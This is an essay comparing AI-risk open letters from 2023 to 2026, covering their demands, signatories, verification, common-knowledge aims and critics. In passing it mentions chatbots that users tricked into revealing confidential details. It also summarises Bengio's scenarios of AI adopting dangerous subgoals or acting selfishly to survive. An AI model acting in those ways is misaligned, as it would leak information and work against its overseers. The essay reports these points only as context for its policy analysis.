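# Size of the ask and breadth of support in AI risk statements

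## What a public statement asks of the people who sign it

Since 2023, people worried about the dangers of artificial intelligence have published short public statements and gathered signatures for them. Some call for a specific act by specific companies, while others say only that a danger deserves attention. The two best known came out ten weeks apart in the spring of 2023 and differ greatly in what they ask.

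The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* appeared on 30 May that year. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

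The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter. All three (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed the extinction statement, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced. A company that agreed with the pause letter could have acted on it right away by halting a training run or not starting one, whereas the extinction statement included no action for a company to take.

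Both organisations aim to reduce large risks from technology. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is a think tank with staff in the United States and Europe. Its staff wrote the pause letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signers did not help draft it. The Center for AI Safety, directed by Dan Hendrycks, is a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on society-wide AI risks.

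To train a model, a company uses computers to process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes so much computing power that few companies can pay for it. The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQs that its call concerned "a very small pool of actors". It also suggested using the total computation in a training run to determine which systems count as more powerful than GPT-4.

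### Three parts of an ask

The size of an ask is easier to judge in three parts: what a signer must believe, what the signer demands of others, and what the signer promises to do. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews sociological work on protest that similarly divides a movement's message into a diagnosis of the problem, a proposed remedy and a reason to join in. Diagnosis and remedy correspond roughly to belief and demand. But the reason to join comes from organisers, so the signer's promises need a separate category.

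Signers of the pause letter endorsed many demands at once. They called for a public and verifiable pause, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They also called for shared safety protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and for seven kinds of governance measure, from watermarking to legal liability. Someone who supported the pause but distrusted the liability rules had to endorse both or not sign.

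The letter accommodated a wider range of beliefs than its reputation suggests. It listed propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilisation as dangers, and its main text never mentioned extinction. Signers had to accept that AI companies were in an "out-of-control race", but someone who worried mainly about propaganda could still sign sincerely.

People who sign the extinction statement publicly endorse a strong belief, that AI might end the human species and that this possibility belongs in the same class as nuclear war. They demand little, since "a global priority" specifies neither an action nor who must take it, and they promise nothing.

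Neither text appears to require a promise from its signers, and for most of them neither did. The historian Yuval Noah Harari could sign the pause letter and keep writing books, but Altman would have had to change what his company was doing. A demand on all AI labs becomes a promise when the signer runs one, so the size of an ask depends on who is reading it as well as on the wording. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, signed both texts, but his company was best known for generating images, and a pause above the level of GPT-4 would have had little effect on it.

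Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, wrote that the statement's lack of detail probably attracted Altman and the Anthropic president Daniela Amodei because it left their future options open. Altman had given a different reason for disliking the pause letter, saying that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer fairly pointed out that the 22-word statement has even less nuance. But a request to stop work needs more technical detail than a statement of priorities, and an executive might sincerely object to a badly specified pause. We cannot tell from the signatures alone which motive counted for more.

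A statement can also commit its signers to a lot while being modest in other respects. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, describes the societies that campaigned against footbinding in China, drawing on work by the political scientist Gerry Mackie. Members pledged in public not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. They demanded nothing of a government or a company, but their pledge affected their children's marriages, a much larger commitment than any signer of the extinction statement made.

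In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi places this statement between the two from 2023. That is reasonable as a rough ranking, but a single scale hides two differences from the six-month pause. The prohibition goes further because it has no end date, but it applies to a kind of system that nobody had yet built, which was more remote from companies' work at the time.

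In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 had signed within about a day. Signers of this pacing statement had to believe only that a slowdown might one day be needed, not that one was already needed.

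### Costs that are not in the text

Some people agree with every word of a statement and still refuse to sign. The best evidence on why comes from *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, in which Ishual and colleagues list the reasons they heard from people who shared their view but declined to sign. They had circulated a short text in favour of a ban among people who had done technical research on AI safety, mostly outside the leading companies. Some felt that taking a position on policy needed more thought than stating an opinion on facts. Others disliked the wording, or would have signed if the text had also mentioned their own particular concern. Some did not want to put themselves forward, and some thought they were not expert enough to sign. The organisers give no counts and were arguing against these objections as they reported them, so the list shows some of the reasons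 people decline but not how common each one is.

Working for a company can also deter people from signing. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work with the US military. The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023) reports that Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, shared the objection but did not sign. He left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without weighing the effect on the company's business. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* quotes him as saying, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." He has since signed the extinction statement, where his name is listed first.

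Hinton's case cannot show whether the smaller ask persuaded him to sign, because both the text and his employment changed between March and May. The same caution applies, less strongly, to anyone else whose circumstances or opinions changed that spring.

The pacing statement gives clearer evidence of people's reluctance to sign publicly, because its organisers let people sign anonymously. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signers on 28 July, of whom 267 were anonymous. Nearly a quarter of the people who supported the text enough to sign it therefore kept their names off the public list. It is impossible to say how many of them would not have signed without that option, but it is hard to believe that all of them would have.

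### How many signed, and who they were

Breadth of support can mean the number of signatures or the variety of the signers, and people often confuse the two. The pause letter has far more signatures than the extinction statement, which had about 350 at its launch. The PDF edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) gives 27,565 signatures as of 5 May 2023, and the counter on the website has since passed 31,000. The counter is imprecise. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* records a reading of 33,705 from February 2026, while another copy of the page shows 31,810.

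The Future of Life Institute invited anyone to sign its call for a pause through a form on its website. The Center for AI Safety also had a form, but it published only names it considered notable enough, under the headings "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The number of names on an open list depends on how many people hear of it and take the time to sign, whereas the organisers of a selected list largely determine the number themselves by deciding whom to approach and how notable a signatory must be. The difference in signatures therefore doesn't show that the pause was ninety times as popular.

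An open list attracts false names. The Future of Life Institute admitted that some people had added others "incorrectly and maliciously" in the first days of the pause letter, after the text leaked onto social media ahead of its planned release. The institute now checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each signature. It marks a signature as verified only after direct contact with the signer or a public declaration by them. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signers by email or personal contact from the start, which is much easier with hundreds than with tens of thousands. A commenter on the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction*, who had signed the pause letter, saw this as an advantage of the shorter list and added that large numbers of names overwhelm readers.

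Absences from a selected list of signatories are hard to interpret. Elon Musk signed the pause letter but was missing from the extinction statement when it came out. He may have refused to sign, or he may never have been asked.

When a statement is open only to a known group, readers can work out what percentage of the group signed. The AI researcher Andrew Trask did this for the pacing statement, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces the results. The signers included 546 people from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%), and 199 from Google and DeepMind together (1.9%). The percentages help keep the raw counts in proportion, since even with 350 signers, about 97% of OpenAI's staff had not signed. Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement, though, given the drawbacks of signing described above and the fact that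 the list had only just opened.

A statement's signers can be varied in some ways and not in others. Those who signed the pacing statement came from rival companies but a single industry. The press release for the extinction statement lists philosophers, climate scientists, legal scholars and professors from Chinese universities alongside the company heads. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, from AISafety.info, a volunteer project that explains AI risk, slightly overstates that support by crediting the statement with the backing of all the major AI company leaders. The Center for AI Safety itself noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The superintelligence statement has 134,015 signatures on the Institute's website. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called its signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, pointing to religious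 leaders and to political figures from both left and right. No head of an AI company had signed at its launch, however, so whether the group counts as broad depends on whether the reader cares more about the signers' politics or their employers.

### Why organisers want common knowledge

The Center for AI Safety says on the page for its statement that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the same phrase about opposition to a rush to build superintelligence. In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

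Chwe uses the example of a march to explain why this matters. Suppose a million people would each like to march, but only if the others do too. If each knows only their own wish, they all stay home, see that nobody marched, and conclude that they were right. Persuading them individually that the cause is good changes nothing, because they already think so. An organiser has to make their willingness visible to all of them at once. A researcher who privately fears that AI could cause extinction, and who expects colleagues to laugh, is in much the same position. If the Center had collected the same opinions in confidence, each researcher would have felt as alone as before.

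Some experimental evidence supports the idea that publicity creates common knowledge. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed people videos in which, for example, two security guards saw a coffee spill, either in plain view of each other or each from behind a bookshelf. Participants then judged whether a guard could have a belief about the other's beliefs that ran to 18 layers. The researchers used this belief, which is too complex for anyone to follow, as a stand-in for an endless series. When the guards had seen each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that the belief was justified, compared with 17.5% when both were hidden. The gap was smaller in the first study, which used written stories, with 63.3% agreeing for public events and 23.3% when only one character knew what the other had seen.

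A field study that Chwe reports is closer to the case of signing a statement than the coffee spill is, because it measured attitudes. Eric Arias tested the effect of a radio drama against domestic violence in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. People who heard it at home on a CD player did not change their attitudes noticeably. Attitudes did change among people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, where each listener knew that the neighbours were listening too.

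If the aim is common knowledge, keeping a statement short and selecting who signs it make more sense, though both can look timid. Hendrycks told *Fortune* that a longer statement can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details". Ishual and colleagues wanted a sentence short enough for an ordinary reader to remember and repeat. Selecting signatories helps because a researcher who wants to know what the profession thinks learns more from fifty names she recognises than from thirty thousand unfamiliar ones.

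But a public statement creates common knowledge only of what its text contains. After 30 May 2023, an OpenAI employee could raise the risk of extinction at work, knowing that Sam Altman, the head of the company, had publicly ranked it with nuclear war and that their colleagues knew this too. The employee could not learn from the statement whether Altman would accept a pause, or on what terms.

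## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The pause letter is about two pages long. The Future of Life Institute based its case partly on a recent statement by OpenAI that developers might one day need an outside review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects might have to agree to limit the growth of their computing power. The institute quoted the passage and added, "We agree. That point is now," so the two organisations' stated positions differed only on timing.

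### What the letter demanded

The call for a pause came with several conditions, some much more exact than others.

| Part of the demand | Specified | Not specified |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | How to measure power |
| Length | At least six months | What would have to happen before the pause ended |
| Verification | The pause must be public and verifiable | Who would check, and how |
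| Participants | "All key actors" | Which companies, and in which countries |
| Fallback | A government moratorium if a pause did not come "quickly" | Which governments, and by what date |
| Use of the time | Joint safety protocols, with audits by independent outside experts | What tests a system would have to pass |

The limit applied only to training, so companies could have gone on selling the models they already had. But it was hard to tell whether a new model would exceed GPT-4, a problem Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute's suggested limit on total computation would have solved this in principle, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so its rivals would have had to guess the limit.

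The letter called for a pause of at least six months and gave no condition for ending it. It also set a much stricter standard, that developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. Signatories who took this literally were endorsing a halt of unknown length. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its FAQs that the measures it wanted would take longer than six months, but said the pause could help build the political will for them.

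The safety protocols were supposed to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase that echoes the test for a criminal conviction. A footnote cites as a precedent the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Those principles require that AI systems not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a weaker standard. Ordinary cars arguably meet it, but it is hard to see how they could be safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

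The letter also asked developers to work with policymakers on governance. It listed new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks to identify AI-made material, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. It gave no figure or deadline for any of these and named no body to carry them out. The Future of Life Institute's later *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) is more specific, calling for a register of large accumulations of computing power and for licences that developers would receive only after proving their systems safe.

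### How many people signed

The letter is dated 22 March but was published about a week later. *Why They're Worried*, a study of the early signers by Struckman and Kupiec (2023), reports that the institute had by then personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later. The institute counted more than 27,000 by early May and "more than 30,000" on 21 September, so growth slowed after the first six weeks.

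Struckman and Kupiec give a much higher figure, over 50,000 in less than two months, but cite no source for it. The most likely explanation is that 50,000 people submitted the form and the institute counted only the names that passed its checks, in which case about 20,000 submissions would have been left off the published list. Neither the institute nor Struckman and Kupiec explain the gap, so 30,000 is the safer number to use.

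According to the institute's FAQs, the signers include over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. The page is dated 31 March, when the whole list had only about 1,800 names, but the institute kept updating the page after that date.

The best-known signers included Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield and the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang. Three research scientists at DeepMind also signed, including Victoria Krakovna, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Frontier AI companies therefore had some staff on the list from the start, but these staff did not have the power to order a pause.

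### Why others refused

Sam Altman complained at an MIT event on 13 April 2023 that the letter was missing "technical nuance". SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he also said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. According to Business Insider, he agreed with parts of the letter and said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety between finishing its training and releasing it.

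Delaying the release of a finished model gives a company time to find faults before the public uses it. The pause in training that the letter asked for would keep a more capable model from being built, and would also slow the race between companies. OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 that April, so a promise not to do so would have changed little at first, but the company would have given up the freedom to start whenever it chose.

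Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest people to warn that AI could kill everyone, refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it" (Yudkowsky, 2023). In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called the moratorium better than none and said that he respected everyone who had signed. He wanted a worldwide end to large training runs, and thought that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to get it. He knew this was a lot to ask, and expected politicians to agree only if they realised that their own children would otherwise die.

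Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, signed the letter, but Yudkowsky did not. They held very similar views about AI, so their disagreement was probably about what signing means. Someone can sign a demand they find inadequate because it is a step in the right direction, or refuse because signing would endorse a description of the danger that they find much too mild.

Other critics rejected the letter's picture of the risks. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied on their blog, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, the effect on jobs and safety were among the main risks of AI, but argued that in each case the letter described a speculative version of the problem and ignored one that was already hurting people:

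- The letter warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that producing false material is easy and spreading it is the hard part. They worried more about people trusting careless output, and cited the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles that it had drafted with an automated tool.
- The letter asked whether we should automate away all jobs. They thought that exam results said little about a model's usefulness at work, and that the nearer danger was a shift of power from workers to companies. Artists were already seeing firms train image generators on their work without paying them.
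- The letter raised the loss of control over civilisation. They pointed to security flaws in existing chatbots, which users had already tricked into revealing confidential details.

A pause on new models would have done nothing about these existing harms. Kapoor and Narayanan also expected it to fail at its own aim, because language models were cheap to build compared with nuclear weapons and the knowledge was already widespread. One model in the same class as GPT-3 could run on a 2020 laptop. This is a good argument against trying to contain small models, but the letter covered only training runs beyond GPT-4, which few companies could afford. Their point about existing harms is harder for the institute to answer, because it applies no matter who can afford a training run.

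Some of the sharpest criticism came from people whose research the letter cited. Its footnotes begin with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the four as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. They objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" around these recommendations. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says regulation should aim at transparency, accountability and the prevention of exploitative labour practices. The four accepted some of the letter's demands but refused to support it, mainly because they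 disagreed with its claims about AI.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher cited in the footnotes, told Reuters that AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing people implied only that they supported the sentence citing them, not the whole letter. Dan Hendrycks, whose work was also cited, defended the letter.

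The Future of Life Institute answered the broader criticisms in its FAQs. It said that present harms were "deeply concerning" and that work on them did not exclude work on later ones. It responded to the charge of hype by saying that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at most tasks, but that existing systems could already be misused. It cited a 2022 study in which researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could also design new biochemical weapons. It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, as some people feared.

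The institute's precedent for a pause came from recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, when scientists stopped certain experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safety rules. This shows that a research field can stop and start again. But the biologists halted experiments in their own field, whereas most signers of the letter were asking others to stop. The institute thought the AI companies would welcome a pause if all of them publicly committed to it, since none would fall behind. That may have been true of some, but the letter gave a company head no way to sign on the condition that the others did.

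### What early signers wanted

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, asked early signers why they had signed. Their study, written for a course in spring 2023, was not peer-reviewed. They contacted the first hundred signers whose email addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers. People who had no time to talk could fill in a form. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

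Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Several still liked the idea. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought that stepping back for a while would be "a particularly wise decision". Others disagreed with the text they had signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University whom the institute lists among its most prominent signers, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

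Most did not share its more apocalyptic fears either. They talked about misinformation, fraud, people becoming attached to chatbots, and the concentration of power in a few companies, and most mentioned lost jobs. They agreed that AI development was moving too fast and that the free market could not be left to manage it alone.

Many signed to get attention from politicians or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said regulators would make a difference, not a thousand signatures. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names at the top to give the letter public impact. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the market. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed. Reiner thought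 the letter gave companies cover for being cautious, though he admitted that nobody could know whether they had slowed down.

When the students asked signatories what should happen next, their answers differed even more. Perilli and James Koppel had both signed the request for a six-month pause, but Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. He wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data and methods. Koppel, a programmer who worried about extinction, thought nobody could safely build anything stronger than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try.

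The sample is small and self-selected. About a quarter of those contacted replied, and the institute had recruited many early signers personally, so they may differ from the thousands who found the form online. Most of the interviews that the students date took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that no company would pause, and some people may have played down hopes they had held in March. I would not turn these answers into percentages. But when people admit that they signed something they disagreed with or had not finished reading, they are easier to believe because the admission is mildly embarrassing.

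If these signers are at all typical, signing the letter did not commit people to its concrete demand. In that case, the signature count shows that many people wanted to express concern about the speed of AI development, but not how many wanted a six-month pause at the level of GPT-4. The institute accepted this way of signing and said in its FAQs that signers did not have to agree with everything.

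The size of the ask therefore depended partly on how a person read the letter. Vardi and the four critics of its "hype" were all more worried about present dangers than about doomsday. Vardi signed because he treated his signature as support for the general message, while the critics judged the letter by its claims and refused. A professor could sign on Vardi's terms with little risk, but if Altman had signed and OpenAI had then trained a stronger model, rivals and journalists would have quoted the letter against him.

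### What followed

No company paused. Elon Musk, the most famous signer, was building his own AI company. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reports that a business filing dates the company's founding to 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter's date. He launched it publicly as xAI in July. By then he had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project, according to a newspaper report cited by Fortune (2023). Fortune also reported that Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the rival company Inflection AI, told reporters he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed a call for a pause while speeding up his own work.

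Starting a company did not break the letter's terms, because a newcomer had no model anywhere near GPT-4. But a pause at that level would have held back the leaders while Musk caught up, and some people suspected that this was its purpose. Tegmark told Reuters that the idea was "hilarious" and that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. The Musk Foundation was, however, a major donor to the institute.

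Musk later said he had known signing was "futile" and had only wanted to be on record as recommending a pause, Benzinga reports. Many of the academics whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had expected just as little from the letter. They drew less criticism than Musk, presumably because, unlike him, they were not buying AI processors.

Tegmark gave a similar account of the institute's own aims in an interview with Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal, he said, was to make it safe for people to voice their anxiety about AI, because many kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites. They faced the same problem as Chwe's marchers, who each wait to learn that the others are willing.

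Tegmark's account is in some tension with the institute's March FAQs, which described a pause by the competing companies as "the central hope". But people can hope for things they do not expect, and the same FAQs also mentioned gathering political will. Interviews with signers that spring support his account too. Still, no pause had happened by September, so he had an obvious reason to judge the letter by something else.

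He had also changed his idea of a pause and now wanted a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would make companies prove their systems were safe before proceeding. According to The Decoder, he expected a pause to follow naturally once safety standards were agreed. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* that the British government's AI safety summit that November was the best hope for slowing development.

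Axios credited the letter with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. The institute cited hearings in Congress, meetings at the White House, a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law and polls showing public concern as signs that the letter had changed the debate. All of these followed the letter, but they also followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which would have worried politicians anyway, and some came after the extinction statement.

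One of the institute's early examples is weaker still. The institute noted that, in the week of the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, so the complaint looks more like a parallel effort by the same circle of people than a result of the letter. The institute also says that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics. That would be a more direct effect, but the institute is the only source for it.

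The letter probably made it easier to talk publicly about slowing AI down. Tegmark, Axios and several of the signers interviewed that spring describe this effect, which only required people to notice who had signed. There is much less evidence that the letter changed policy. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed, complained six months later that there had been plenty of talk and "photo opportunities" but no new laws. Hoffman thought the letter had damaged its organisers' credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they would need later.

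Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026, almost three and a half years after the letter. By then the models were far more capable than GPT-4.

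## The May 2023 sentence on extinction risk

Most people who refused to sign the pause letter could name something specific in it that they disliked, such as its account of the dangers or its lack of technical detail. The statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023 was so short that it contained few specifics to object to. But it did make one large claim, which at least one well-known signer turned out not to believe.

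### What each phrase commits a signer to

The first word, "mitigating", means making something less likely or less severe. A signer does not have to think that anyone can eliminate the danger, or that AI companies should slow down. In its ordinary sense, the word covers both a company hiring more safety researchers while it trains a bigger model and a government banning that model.

The statement's large claim is in the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI". Signers accept that this risk exists and is big enough to be worth reducing, but they don't give a probability or a date. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction over the next century could sign, and so could someone who expects it within ten years.

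The sentence also contains nothing about what the dangers are, how to reduce them or who should do it, as the German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Shortly before the release, the Center had published a discussion of Yoshua Bengio's views on how AI might threaten humanity. Signers did not have to be convinced by any of the four routes he described: a malicious person gives an AI a harmful instruction, a developer specifies a goal badly, an AI adopts a dangerous subgoal on the way to a harmless goal, or something like evolution favours AI systems that act selfishly to survive.

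The phrase "a global priority" leaves open how many other priorities there are and which takes precedence when two conflict. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who says he initiated the statement, has since written an essay with a stronger title, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026). A government that ranked AI tenth on a list of global priorities could still claim to agree with the 2023 sentence, but not with the essay's title.

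The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes objected that reducing the risk of extinction from anything at all should be a global priority. His objection also helps explain why so many people could sign. Someone who believes that AI might end humanity will almost automatically agree that reducing the risk should be a priority, so signing required little beyond that belief.

The last phrase, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", roughly indicates how much effort the signers wanted. It may mean only that AI belongs on the same list as the other two, or that it deserves as much money and attention as they get. Downes noticed that climate change was missing from the list.

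The security expert Bruce Schneier signed because of this comparison. Two days after the release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had thought that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that spending as much effort on it as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to that word and should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

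His reading is understandable. A pandemic or a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so a reader who starts from those examples pictures a catastrophe short of extinction.

Other supporters read more into the sentence than it contains. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), Scott Niekum, a signatory who runs an AI research group at the University of Massachusetts, described threats ranging from near-term effects on minority populations to catastrophes much later. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*, reports that Connor Leahy, head of the London AI company Conjecture, treated the sentence as an explicit statement by the industry that it wanted regulation. Some of the executives had said elsewhere that they wanted it, but the 22-word sentence doesn't mention regulation.

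### A stronger belief and a weaker demand

The extinction statement was harder to sign than the pause letter for people who worried only about propaganda or lost jobs. They could sincerely sign the letter, but they had no good reason to endorse a sentence about extinction.

Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, was one of them. Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, reports that he had signed the pause letter because he feared job losses and disliked technology companies taking people's data without consent. In late May he was invited to sign the new statement and declined after thinking about it. He thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had a weak scientific basis, and he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19. Nobody has counted how many others signed the first text and refused the second, but his case shows that a statement calling for less action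 can still lose signers if they have to accept a stronger claim.

Andrew Ng, one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, took a similar view of the belief. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers the following week, he said he respected Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". Organisers probably could not have won him over by softening the demand, since they had asked for almost nothing.

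### How the organisers drafted and circulated it

Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction from AI had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared talking about it would hurt their careers. Politicians did not take it seriously either. At the end of March 2023, White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre laughed when a reporter asked her about the fear that "literally everyone on Earth will die" (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*). Krueger opened his *New Scientist* article *Facing ai extinction* (2023) with her laughter and asked why more experts were not speaking up.

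The statement came out less than six weeks after that article. Krueger says he initiated the statement, while the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* credits the Center with writing it. Both can be true if the idea was his and the Center wrote the text.

The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that it then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. By the time Brena heard about it, the organisers could use the early names to attract more. His invitation came from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which was helping the organisers collect signatures, and had the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". A researcher who feared looking foolish could see that these three had already taken that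 risk.

Brownell attributes the two texts of 2023 to a coordinated and well-funded campaign, and points out that both organisations had received money from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, replied that it had received none since 2020 and had contacted people in its network because the statement matched its own goals. Because the same people recruited for both texts, the two lists are not independent measures of what AI researchers thought, though there is nothing improper about one non-profit helping another with a petition.

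Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept the text short to unite experts who agreed that powerful AI was dangerous but disagreed about the specific risks or the remedies. He told Roose that the Center had not wanted to promote "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because such a list "dilutes the message". Each added item gives some potential signers a reason to refuse, as he had also warned, and gives journalists something to write about instead of the main point. The pause letter had both problems.

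By keeping the text short, the Center avoided quarrels over details, but it also gained at least one signature, Schneier's, from someone who did not hold the belief it expressed. A longer text might have made clear to him that he was endorsing a claim about human extinction, and he would then presumably have declined to sign.

### Who signed and who did not

The list grew from more than 350 names at its release to more than 500, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. The signers came from over two dozen countries, including China, Russia and India.

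Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei attracted most of the attention, but others at their companies signed too, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, signed, as did Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection AI, whose co-founder Reid Hoffman had been very critical of the pause letter. Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu also signed.

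The main absence among the signatories was Meta's leadership, including Yann LeCun, who led its AI research and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio. Richard Sutton, another pioneer of the field, had firmly refused to sign the pause letter when Bengio approached him. Nobody asked him to sign the extinction statement, and he assumed this was because the organisers already knew his answer. His name is missing for a different reason from Brena's, but readers cannot tell this from the list.

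### The objections and the replies

Critics such as Meyer said that company heads gave up nothing by signing, because the statement left their options open. This is largely right about the text, since a signer could help start a new AI company without contradicting it. Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI signed the statement, and TIME reports that Hendrycks became the company's safety adviser, with no equity and a salary of one dollar a year. He had warned that a new AI company started by Musk would probably add to the competition, and he stood by that warning after he took the job.

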